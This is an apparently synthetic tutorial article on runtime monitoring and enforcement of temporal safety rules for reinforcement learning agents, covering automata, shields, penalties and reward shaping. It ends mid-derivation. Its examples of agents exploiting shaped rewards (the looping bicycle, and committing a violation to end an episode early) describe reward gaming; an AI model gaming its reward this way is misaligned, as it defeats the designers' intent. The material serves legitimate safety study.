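# Runtime Enforcement of Safety Properties on Reinforcement Learning Agents

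## A learning agent and the places where a monitor can act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated building or a real road. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Nothing in this procedure stops the agent from trying an action that wrecks a robot or injures someone. Runtime enforcement is one family of methods for preventing such actions. While the agent runs, a second program, called the monitor, checks its behaviour against a rule that engineers wrote in advance. In some designs, the monitor also intervenes before the agent breaks the rule.

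### States, actions and reward

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a robot on a grid, a state might record the robot's cell, the direction it faces and whether the light is on. The actions might be to move forward, turn left, turn right, toggle a switch and wait. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state, which is what "Markov" means.

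The model includes probabilities because the same action does not always have the same result. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone in a windy city. From one cell of the map, the action "north" moves the drone one cell north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into a building.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 10 that comes twenty steps after the first adds about 8.2 to the return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

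The agent changes its policy during training, then does its job during deployment, normally with a fixed policy. Safety is a problem in both periods, for different reasons.

### Why learning by trial is dangerous

During training, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know. Many of the most successful algorithms are model-free, meaning they build no model of the environment and learn only from what happened when the agent acted. Such an agent cannot predict that a cell of water will destroy it. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) points out that it must try many unsafe behaviours to learn that they are unsafe.

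In *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues generated 150 random grids for a simulated robot, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, with water on a quarter of the free cells. The robot received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for stepping into water, which ended the attempt, and −0.005 for every step. Without a monitor, the agents that eventually learned the task drowned on average between about 2,700 and 8,300 times per training run, depending on grid size. The figure for the largest grids rests on very few runs, because the agent learned the task in only 2% of the 300 unmonitored runs there. The simulation can restart after each drowning, but a physical robot would be destroyed.

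Harm during training also occurs outside grids and robots. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that the company took this step after a series of incidents.

An agent can remain unsafe after it has finished learning. In one of the runs that Mallozzi and colleagues plot, the unmonitored robot keeps drowning long after its learning has settled. This is partly because policies often keep some randomness. But even a perfectly learned policy can be unsafe, because other gains can outweigh a small risk of disaster in the expected return. Suppose, with the rewards above and no discounting, that a safe route to the goal takes 120 steps and a shortcut takes 20 but carries a 2% risk of drowning at the end. The safe route has an expected return of 10 − 0.6 = 9.4. The shortcut has an expected return of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 − 0.1 = 9.5,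 so the optimal policy takes the shortcut.

### Labels, traces and temporal rules

Safety rules refer to labels, which are yes-or-no facts about the current situation, such as "facing water" or "light on". With labels, a rule about water does not have to list every position from which the robot could step into water. A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of labels that are true in that state.

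A run of the agent then produces a trace, the sequence of labels and actions at each step. Definitions vary slightly. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) puts only labels in the trace, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) includes both what the system receives and what it does. The wider definition is convenient for enforcement, which usually depends on whether a particular action is acceptable in a particular situation.

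Here is a short trace of the grid robot:

1. No labels; the robot moves forward.
2. "Facing switch"; it toggles the switch.
3. "Facing switch" and "light on"; it turns right.
4. "Facing door" and "light on"; it moves forward, through the open door.

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, can express rules about such sequences exactly. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). In the table, p and q stand for any labels, actions or smaller formulas, and "enter" means moving forward while facing the door.

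| Operator | When it holds at a given step | A rule for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds at the following step | X light: the light is on one step from now |
| G p (always) | p holds at this step and every later one | G ¬water: the robot is never on a water cell |
| F p (eventually) | p holds at this step or some later one | F goal: the robot reaches the goal sooner or later |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬enter U light: the robot stays out of the room until the light is on, and the light does come on |
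| p W q (weak until) | as for until, except that q may never hold, provided p then holds forever | ¬enter W light: the robot stays out of the room for as long as the light has not come on |

The trace above satisfies both of the last two rules, since the light comes on at step 3 and the robot enters at step 4. A robot that dithers forever in a dark first room satisfies the weak version and breaks the strong one, although no single moment of its run shows the failure. (The next section takes up what a monitor can conclude from a run that is still going on.)

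Operators can also be nested. Alshiekh and colleagues construct the formula G(r ∨ X g), which holds if, at every step, r is true at that step or g is true at the next. If r and g both mean "the light is on", the formula requires that the room is never dark for two steps in a row.

Nesting temporal operators changes the meaning of a rule in ways that are easy to miss. Mallozzi and colleagues state in words that the light should have been turned on before the robot enters a room, and write this rule, in effect, as G(¬enter W light). The outer "always" makes the requirement start again at every step, so the formula forbids entry if the light has gone on and then off again. The rule as worded, and the plain ¬enter W light in the table, would allow entry in that case.

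### The monitor in the loop

At each step, the agent observes the state and proposes an action, the environment executes it, and the agent receives a reward and a new observation. A monitor adds a check to this loop, but raw observations must first be converted into labels it can use. In WiseML, built by Mallozzi and colleagues, a perception component does this. In the software presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the user writes a translation function that maps each observation to a state of a simplified model and drops details irrelevant to safety.

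Designers separately choose whether the monitor only reports the result of its check, changes the reward, or blocks or replaces the action. WiseML lets the engineer make this choice for each rule. A monitor in "shaping" mode affects only the reward, while one in "enforcing" mode also affects the action.

Suppose a robot observes water directly in front of it and proposes to move forward. The rule is G ¬(facing water ∧ forward). From the label and the proposed action, the monitor determines that executing the action would break the rule. The three roles do not differ up to this point.

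If the monitor may only report violations, the action goes through. The robot drowns, the environment returns a reward of −10, and the monitor logs the violation. The agent learns exactly what it would have learned without the monitor, but the people who run the system can use the log to count violations, compare policies or decide whether to stop the training.

If the monitor may change the reward, the robot still drowns, but the agent receives a lower reward. WiseML subtracts 0.1 for a violation, which would change the reward from −10 to −10.1. This difference is trivial because the environment already penalizes drowning heavily. The same penalty is proportionally much larger for the rule about the light. When the robot enters a dark room, the environment returns only the usual −0.005 for a step, and the monitor would change that to −0.105, twenty-one times as much. Changing the reward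 in this way is called reward shaping. It gives the agent a signal where the environment supplies none, but it affects only later choices.

A monitor that is allowed to block actions stops the forward move before it reaches the environment, and another action takes its place. In WiseML the engineer can name that action in advance (for the light rule, toggling the switch); otherwise the agent must keep proposing actions until one passes. The environment executes the acceptable action and returns the reward for it. WiseML then subtracts 0.1 for the blocked attempt, so that the agent learns from the mistake even though the move was not executed. This penalty is optional, and Alshiekh and colleagues count it as an advantage of their enforcers that the reward can stay unchanged.

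The monitor can also act before the agent proposes an action. It gives the agent a list of the actions that are acceptable in the current state, and the agent chooses from the list. For the robot facing water, the list would omit "forward", so the robot would never propose it. Pranger and Könighofer offer both arrangements, and note that the list works only with learning algorithms that can take such a restriction as an input.

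A monitor that only reports can log an event a second late, but an enforcer must decide before the action takes effect. Könighofer and colleagues stress in their 2022 survey that an enforcer cannot pause the environment while it computes. It may also have to decide well before a violation would occur. An enforcer can keep a robot out of water by blocking only the last step, but it must make a car speeding towards a cliff brake long before the edge. Enforcers known as shields use a model to look ahead in such cases.

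### What to ask of a guarantee

Claims that a method makes an agent "safe" can mean different things, and the first thing to establish is whether they cover learning, execution, or both. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning strictly, as learning an optimal policy while satisfying the rule during both. A blocking monitor can meet that standard for as long as it stays in place, but reward shaping alone cannot, because the agent has to break the rule to receive the penalty. Reward shaping instead lowers the risk after training, when the reward no longer affects the agent and safety depends on what the policy has learned.

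Guarantees also differ in how much they leave to chance. An absolute guarantee rules out every violation. A probabilistic guarantee limits the probability of a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli, for example, seek the policy with the highest value among those that keep the rule with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, an average of up to ten runs in a thousand may break the rule. A guarantee in expectation is weaker still, because it limits only the average amount of violation. A limit of 0.1 violations per run allows one violation in every tenth run, or ten violations in every hundredth run.

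Methods differ mostly in their assumptions. An enforcer that predicts the consequences of an action needs information about how the environment behaves. RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, has three versions, whose guarantees depend on how much of this information is available. If the transition probabilities are known, the method guarantees its safety level from the start of training. If it has to estimate them from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns no model, the proof concerns what the method eventually converges to. Even an absolute guarantee is relative to a model. As Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2025 review, if the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield gives no protection against it.

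In 1,500 training runs monitored by WiseML, the robot never drowned. But Mallozzi and colleagues tested the monitors only during training, and they assume that the rules are right and that the perception component makes no errors. If that component misses a water cell, the label "facing water" is set to false and the rule holds on the trace that the monitor checks, so the monitor does not stop the robot from moving forward and drowning.

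## What a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run

A temporal rule applies to a whole run, but a monitor has to judge the run from the steps so far. Sometimes those steps are enough. If the rule is that the grid robot must never be on a water cell, the run violates it as soon as the robot steps into water, whatever the robot does later. For other rules, no number of steps is enough to decide whether the run satisfies them.

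### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider formalized it in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, or trace, and extend a run that stops by repeating its last state forever. A property is then the set P of infinite traces that satisfy a given rule.

P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix u such that no continuation of u is in P. Such a u is called a bad prefix. For G ¬water, any finite trace that contains a step on water is a bad prefix. Every violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable step, and no later steps can undo it.

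P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation in P, which means that P has no bad prefixes. F goal is an example, because a robot that has wandered for a million steps may still reach the goal. Another example, from Alpern and Schneider, is guaranteed service, where every request eventually receives an answer.

Many rules combine safety and liveness, such as the light rule ¬enter U light, which combines the safety property ¬enter W light with the liveness property F light. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P splits in this way. The safety part contains all traces that have no bad prefix for P, and the liveness part contains all traces that either satisfy P or have a bad prefix for it. A trace in both parts has no bad prefix, so it must satisfy P. The second part is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in it. If the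 finite trace is a bad prefix, any continuation is in the set, and otherwise some continuation satisfies P.

### An automaton for the bomb rule

A monitor for a safety property has to recognise bad prefixes as they occur, without storing the whole trace. For every safety property that linear temporal logic can express, a finite-state machine can do this. The machine is a safety automaton. It has a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a set of safe states and a transition function δ, which determines the next state from the current one and the newest element of the trace. A trace satisfies the rule if the automaton never leaves the safe states. (The literature is inconsistent about notation: Alshiekh and colleagues write F for the set of safe states, while Goodall and Belardinelli use the same letter for the error states.)

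One of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues contains four bombs, and the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The rule is G ¬(bomb ∧ X bomb ∧ X X bomb), where "bomb" is true whenever the robot is on a bomb cell. The automaton for this rule only has to count how many steps in a row the robot has just spent on a bomb, so four states suffice: q₀, q₁ and q₂ for zero, one and two steps, and an error state. If "bomb" is true, the automaton moves from q₀ to q₁, from q₁ to q₂, or from q₂ to the error state. If "bomb" is false, the automaton returns to q₀ from any safe state. It never leaves the error state.

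| Step | Is "bomb" true? | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | q₀ |
| 2 | yes | q₁ |
| 3 | yes | q₂ |
| 4 | no | q₀ |
| 5 | yes | q₁ |
| 6 | yes | q₂ |
| 7 | yes | error |
| 8 | no | error |

The robot spends five of these eight steps on a bomb, but breaks the rule only at step 7. The first seven steps form the shortest bad prefix of the run, and leaving the bomb at step 8 does not undo the violation. The label "bomb" does not distinguish one bomb from another, so the count continues if the robot moves directly from one bomb cell to a neighbouring one. A separate count for each bomb would require a separate label for each.

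### Satisfied, violated or undecided

The automaton above separates traces that have broken the rule from all others, which may include traces on which the rule is certain to hold and traces on which it could still hold or be broken. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. After a finite trace u, the verdict is "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the rule, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. Their example is a program that must not start a thread (a parallel strand of work) before it has finished initialising. Until the program either starts a thread or finishes initialising, both "satisfied" and "violated" would be misleading.

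A good prefix, the counterpart of a bad prefix, is a finite trace that guarantees the property is satisfied however the run continues. Any continuation of a good prefix is also good, and the same holds for bad prefixes. A monitor therefore never has to withdraw a final verdict, provided that the labels are correct.

For G ¬water, the monitor reports "undecided" until the robot steps into water, then "violated". It can never report "satisfied", however long the robot stays dry, because the next step could always be into water. For F goal, the monitor reports "undecided" until the robot reaches the goal and "satisfied" from then on, and it can never report "violated".

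The rule that every request is eventually answered is G(request → F answer), where the arrow means "if … then". Any finite trace, however many requests are open, can be extended to satisfy the rule, by an answer at every later step, or to violate it, by a new request that is never answered. No finite trace is therefore good or bad, so the monitor for this rule has a single state and always outputs "undecided".

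Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no continuation of it can become good or bad. For the request rule, even the empty trace is ugly. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) points out that good, bad and ugly prefixes do not cover all cases, because an undecided trace need not be ugly. For example, while the robot waits outside the dark room, ¬enter U light is undecided, but the next step may settle it.

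Rules that a monitor can never decide are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a public collection of specifications for real systems. For 43 of them (44 by a later count in the same paper), the monitor had only one state and always reported "undecided".

A monitor may never reach a verdict, even on a monitorable rule. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, classifies a set of small formulas, including F p ∨ G r, which is monitorable but not a safety property. If p means "at the goal" and r means "on the road", a robot that leaves the road and never reaches the goal violates this rule, but the verdict is "undecided" at every step because the robot could still reach the goal. By contrast, a monitor reports any violation of a safety property after finitely many steps, so an endless run without an alarm satisfies the property.

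Training is usually divided into episodes, which are single attempts at the task. When an episode ends, the convention of repeating the last state determines whether each rule was satisfied or violated. For instance, a robot that drowns without reaching the goal has violated F goal. This verdict comes too late for the monitor to enforce the rule in that episode.

Some monitors divide "undecided" into "currently true" and "currently false", according to whether the rule would hold if the run stopped now. For the request rule, the verdict would be "currently false" while a request is open. *RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) connects a monitor with these four verdicts to standard learning environments and computes the agent's reward from the monitor's output. In its sample configuration, "true" is worth 1, "false" is worth −1 and both intermediate verdicts are worth 0,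 so a rule that never receives a final verdict would contribute nothing to the reward.

### What a time limit changes

An engineer can make the request rule decidable by adding a deadline. Suppose that an answer must come no later than three steps after the request:

G(request → (answer ∨ X answer ∨ X X answer ∨ X X X answer))

The new rule is a safety property. If three steps pass after a request without an answer, the trace so far is a bad prefix, and the monitor reports "violated". The rule is also stricter than the old one, because an answer after four steps now counts as a violation.

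Under this formula, one answer settles all open requests, so the automaton only has to count how many steps the oldest has been open. It needs one state for when no request is open, three for when the oldest has been open for zero, one or two steps, and an error state. In general, a deadline of k steps requires k + 2 states, so a deadline of 100 steps requires 102.

The number of states grows faster with several kinds of request, each needing its own answer. The counters run independently, so the automaton must distinguish all combinations of their values. With three kinds of request and a deadline of 100 steps, there are 101³, or about a million, safe combinations. In the worst case, the size of a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for the 54 formulas that Bauer and colleagues found monitorable, the number of states was in the same range as the length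 of the formula.

### Why the agent needs the automaton's state

When the robot stands on a bomb, the bomb rule allows it to wait or requires it to leave, depending on whether the automaton is in q₁ or q₂. An agent that observes only the robot's cell receives the same input in both states, so it must choose its action with the same probabilities.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step on a certain bomb cell and nothing elsewhere. The best behaviour the rule allows is to alternate two steps on the cell with one step off it, which earns an average of 2/3 per step. An agent that sees only its current cell cannot follow this pattern. If it waits on the bomb with probability p at each step, it breaks the rule on a fraction p² of its visits, or one visit in a hundred for p = 0.1. To avoid all violations it must never wait, which earns an average of 1/2 per step.

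In that example, the agent can at least be safe by being overcautious, but sometimes even this is impossible. For example, a rule might require a robot in a one-cell lobby with two doors to leave at the next step through the door it entered. If the robot enters equally often through each door and sees only that it is in the lobby, it will break the rule half the time, whatever its policy.

A penalty for violations does not solve the problem. Waiting on the bomb would sometimes bring the penalty and sometimes not, and because the agent could not tell these cases apart, it would learn an average of the two.

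The solution is to give the agent the product state (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. After action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability P(s′ | s, a), and the automaton reads the labels of s′ and moves to q′ = δ(q, L(s′)). The next product state therefore depends only on the current one and the action, so the product is again a Markov decision process and ordinary learning algorithms apply. The agent can now learn to wait when it is in (bomb cell, q₁) and leave when it is in (bomb cell, q₂).

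The product also turns a rule about history into a rule about single states. The agent must avoid every product state in which the automaton is in error. Goodall and Belardinelli use this to compute the probability that a policy satisfies the rule, which is 1 minus the probability that it ever reaches such a state.

Adding the automaton's state to the agent's state enlarges the state space. In a 9 by 9 grid, the four-state bomb automaton turns 81 positions into as many as 324 product states. The agent does not need the automaton's state for rules such as G ¬water, which forbid certain labels at every step, because their automaton has only one state besides the error state and stays in it while the rule holds.

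### When a violation is already certain

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second straight towards a cliff, and the rule is that it must never go over the edge. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the car is 30 metres from the edge, it has not broken the rule, and the automaton is in a safe state. But even with full braking from that moment, the car will reach the edge two seconds later at 10 metres per second, and the monitor will report a violation only then.

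The verdict at 30 metres is "undecided" because the monitor has no model of the car's brakes. Bauer and colleagues count every sequence of labels as a possible continuation, including one in which the car stays on the ground. Bollig gives a more general definition, in which the monitor has a model of the system and considers only the continuations that the model allows. Such a monitor could report "violated" as soon as the distance to the edge is shorter than the stopping distance.

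This is earlier, but still too late to prevent the fall. Suppose the car chooses an action every tenth of a second and travels 2 metres in that time at full speed. At 41 metres from the edge, it can still stop. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it will be at 39 metres and can no longer stop. An enforcer must therefore block "keep driving" at 41 metres, although the verdict there is "undecided" even with a perfect model. To do so, it needs to have identified in advance the states from which the fall is unavoidable, which shields compute from a model of the environment.

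### Predicting violations from past runs

Without such a model, a monitor can still learn from earlier runs which situations tend to end badly. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built a monitor like this for agents that have finished training. It takes the agent's Q-values as input and does not examine the environment. Q-values are the agent's estimates of the return it will collect after each action available in the current state.

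SMARLA first groups similar states by dividing each Q-value by a fixed width d and rounding up. With d = 5, Q-values of 12 and 14 both become 3, while 16 becomes 4. Two states fall into the same group if the results are the same for every action. In one test task, this reduced 247,035 states to 13,171 groups. The monitor then represents an episode as a list of ones and zeros that records which groups the agent has visited so far.

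A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, uses this list to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained it on 2,200 to 4,000 recorded episodes per task, of which 215 to 279 were unsafe. At each step, the monitor computes a 95% confidence interval for this probability from the spread of the trees' votes. In the main setting, it raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%.

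Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes in each of three simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and a violation occurs if the cart moves too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley without crossing the left border. In Highway Driving, the agent must avoid collisions.

| Task | Violations predicted | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left before the violation | Fewest steps left | False alarms |
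|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 41.4 | 104.5 | 67 | 11 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 21.0 | 74.2 | 57 | 2 |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1 | 46 |

The first two results are excellent, leaving dozens of steps to react. Highway Driving is closest to the car at the cliff, and there the monitor missed about a third of the collisions and sometimes gave only one step of warning. False alarms were also frequent. Even if all 59 collisions had set off an alarm at some point, 46 of the 105 alarms, or 44%, would have been false. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the warning. When Zolfagharian and colleagues used the lower end of the confidence interval instead, the average alarm in Cart-Pole came at step 57. The false alarms there disappeared, but 38 remained in Highway Driving.

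These tests measured only prediction. The episodes continued after the alarm, so the results do not show how many violations braking or a human driver could have prevented. The tasks may also have favoured the method, because in all three a violation reduces the agent's reward, either directly or by ending the episode early. A well-trained agent's Q-values should therefore fall as danger approaches. If a rule has no effect on the reward, the Q-values may contain little information about it.

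Unlike a verdict, a prediction is also not final. The estimated probability can rise and then fall again as the episode continues, but no continuation can make a bad prefix safe.

RECREG, a more recent method by Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), can learn a "safety critic" that estimates, for each product state and action, the probability of eventually reaching an error state if a backup policy takes over after that action. The estimate counts early and late violations equally. Because each estimate is for a specific action, RECREG can block that action before the environment executes it. SMARLA's alarm applies to the whole episode and does not identify which action to change.

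## Changing the reward when a rule is broken

The simplest way to use a safety automaton in training is to charge the agent for breaking the rule. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the agent and subtracts a penalty C from the reward at the step on which the automaton enters its error state. If R(s, a, s′) is the original reward, the agent receives

R′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = R(s, a, s′) − C if q is safe and q′ is the error state,

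and the original reward otherwise. This requires neither a model of the environment nor any means of blocking actions. An agent that observes the product state can learn from the new reward with any standard algorithm.

Because the automaton never leaves its error state, this formula penalizes only the first violation. A robot that has overstayed on one bomb could sit on bombs for the rest of the episode with no further penalty. To prevent this, the engineer can reset the automaton after each violation, apply the penalty at every step spent in the error state, or end the episode. Ending the episode can backfire if every step carries a penalty. Suppose the agent has not found the goal and would otherwise wander for another 100 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 each. It would lose 10 by continuing, but only 5 by committing a violation that carries a penalty of 5 and ends the episode.

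### A penalty sets a price

Suppose that reaching the goal pays 10, each step costs 0.1, and the agent can choose between two routes. The short route takes 5 steps and has a 10% chance of one violation, after which the run continues. The safe route takes 10 steps and never breaks the rule. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

- short route: 10 − 0.5 − 0.1C = 9.5 − 0.1C
- safe route: 10 − 1 = 9

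The safe route has the higher expected reward only if the penalty C is greater than 5. With a penalty of 4, the short route is worth 9.1, so the optimal policy takes it and breaks the rule in one run out of ten. The agent loses an average of 0.4 per run to penalties but gains 0.5 by taking fewer steps.

The break-even penalty is the return the safe route gives up, divided by the average number of violations it avoids (here 0.5 / 0.1 = 5). If the short route had a 1% chance of a violation, the penalty would have to exceed 50, and for a 0.1% chance, 500. To choose C in advance, the engineer would need to know the risks and the lengths of the detours, which the agent is usually supposed to learn.

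Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, under fairly general conditions, some finite penalty makes the optimal policy respect the constraint, and any larger penalty also works. They add that the smallest such penalty is often impossible to compute.

For a simpler class of problems, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives an explicit bound. Actions there have predictable results, and an unsafe state is a trap in which the agent receives −C at every step forever. Let r_min and r_max be the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and let H be the longest time for which an agent can put off a violation that has become unavoidable. An action that makes a violation unavoidable earns at most r_max for H steps and −C at each step after that. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step. Comparing the two discounted sums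 shows that safe actions are always better if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

The car driving towards a cliff shows how much the delay matters. If it starts braking just too late, it goes over the edge almost 4 seconds later (40 steps of 0.1 seconds). With rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.5 per step is enough when γ = 0.99, but it has to be about 67 when γ = 0.9, because discounting then shrinks a loss 40 steps ahead to about 1.5% of its size.

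The bound does not hold in environments with chance events, where every route may have some risk. Suppose the safer route in the example also had a 1% chance of a violation, and the run ended after at most 50 steps. Staying at the start would then reduce the total reward by 5. The agent would take the short route for penalties up to about 5.6 and the safer one for penalties between 5.6 and 1,400. Above 1,400, it would stay at the start. Whether that is the right decision depends on how bad a violation is, which a penalty does not measure if an engineer raised it only as a precaution.

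The agent can also estimate the penalty while it learns, so the engineer does not have to guess it. In *ROSARL* (2023), the algorithm keeps updating its estimate and uses it as the reward whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state. One of the test environments is a grid with lava, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) generalizes the penalty on an automaton to a finite-state machine that can generate the whole reward. A reward machine has a set of states U, an initial state u₀ and a set of terminal states F. A function δ_u determines the machine's next state from its current state and the labels that are now true, and a function δ_r assigns a reward function to each machine state. In a "simple" reward machine, δ_r instead outputs a number that depends on the machine's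 state and the labels.

In their running example, a robot in an office building must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any of the decorations on the floor. The machine for this task has two states and an end:

| Machine state | What happens | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | the robot reaches the coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: no coffee yet | the robot breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
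| u₁: has coffee | the robot reaches the office | end | 1 |
| u₁: has coffee | the robot breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
| either | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

The machine contains no explicit penalty. A robot that breaks a decoration loses the chance to earn 1, and the optimal policy can again trade this loss off against others. If the robot's movements were uncertain, a shortcut with a 5% chance of breaking a decoration would keep 95% of the expected reward. With γ = 0.99, a detour of ten extra steps would keep only about 90%, so the optimal policy would take the shortcut.

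The main benefit of a reward machine is that the agent can use its structure. When the agent takes action a in state s and reaches s′, it can use the known machine to compute the reward and next machine state that would have resulted from any other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these results counterfactual experiences, and the agent learns from all of them at once. For example, a robot that walks to the office without coffee also learns from that walk how to get there with coffee.

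An agent can therefore learn about some safety violations without committing them. Under the bomb rule, a robot that waits on a bomb while the automaton is in q₁ does not break the rule. Replaying the same step with the automaton in q₂ leads to the error state and the penalty, so the robot can learn not to wait on a bomb in that state. This works only if the violation depends on history. For the rule G ¬water, replaying a dry step never produces a step into water, so the robot has to enter the water to learn the consequence.

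### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) addresses the case where the rule and the agent come from different people, who describe the world in different terms. The name comes from *Star Wars*, where a restraining bolt is a device that limits what a droid can do. The paper's bolt works through rewards instead of physical restriction. It consists of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), where φᵢ is a temporal formula for finite traces and rᵢ is a reward that the agent receives when its trace satisfies φᵢ.

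One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It perceives its own position and the locations of people and items, and earns a reward for each delivery. The bolt adds the rules that everyone should receive exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors should get no alcohol. It checks these rules with its own sensors, which detect each guest's identity, age and what they have already received. The bolt sends the robot only the additional reward and the current state of each formula's automaton, not its sensor readings.

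De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this is enough for ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent learns on the product of its own states and the automata's states, and an optimal policy there is also optimal for the original problem. Their proof assumes that the bolt's hidden features carry no further information about what happens next. In the party experiment, guests sat in fixed positions, so the robot could learn which seats should get no alcohol. If guests had changed seats between episodes, the robot could not have identified minors in advance.

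### What the experiments measured

De Giacomo and colleagues tested bolts on the party task, on a children's game and on Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball to remove bricks. In Breakout, the bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. An agent that could also shoot at the bricks trained for five minutes on a 4-by-6 wall, and one that could only move the paddle trained for an hour on a 4-by-5 wall. In the party task, with two guests and four deliveries, the robot took about a minute of simulation to find a policy that satisfied the rule. These results show that the method can work, but not how often it fails, because the researchers chose the training times so that the agent would always find a policy consistent with the rule.

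Unniyankal and colleagues trained agents to swing up a pendulum and keep it within 0.5 radians of the vertical, using either a monitor's reward or the environment's own hand-written one. The monitor's reward was 1 for each step within this range and −1 for each step outside it, over episodes of 200 steps. The hand-written reward depended on angle, speed and effort. With the PPO learning algorithm, agents reached an average return of about 130 before 250,000 training steps on the monitor's reward, and after about 300,000 on the hand-written one. Two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, reached about 150 in fewer than 20,000 steps with the monitor's reward, so the choice of algorithm mattered far more than the choice of reward.

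A return of 150 means that the pendulum was in range for 175 of the 200 steps and out of range for 25. Some out-of-range steps are unavoidable when the pendulum starts low. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a monitor's verdicts, but following the rule was the whole task, so it did not test what happens when breaking the rule would bring the agent more reward, as on the short route.

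### Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged

Engineers often add rewards for progress, because an agent rewarded only at the goal may take a long time to find it. These added rewards can distort the task. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle on a short row of positions. The agent receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. If the engineer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. Riding forward and back then earns 1 in total, and the agent can repeat this forever without reaching the goal. Similarly, the simulated cyclist in Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

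Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The engineer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state. The agent then receives, in addition to its usual reward,

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the bicycle, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, with γ = 1. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4, so riding forward and back gives a total of −2, as it did before the shaping.

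The same cancellation happens on every path. Over n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

All potentials in between cancel. The first term on the right shrinks to zero in an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, and it is zero in a run that ends if terminal states have potential 0. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for all policies because it depends only on the starting state.

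The proof in Klassen's slides uses Q-values. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which E is the average over possible next states:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

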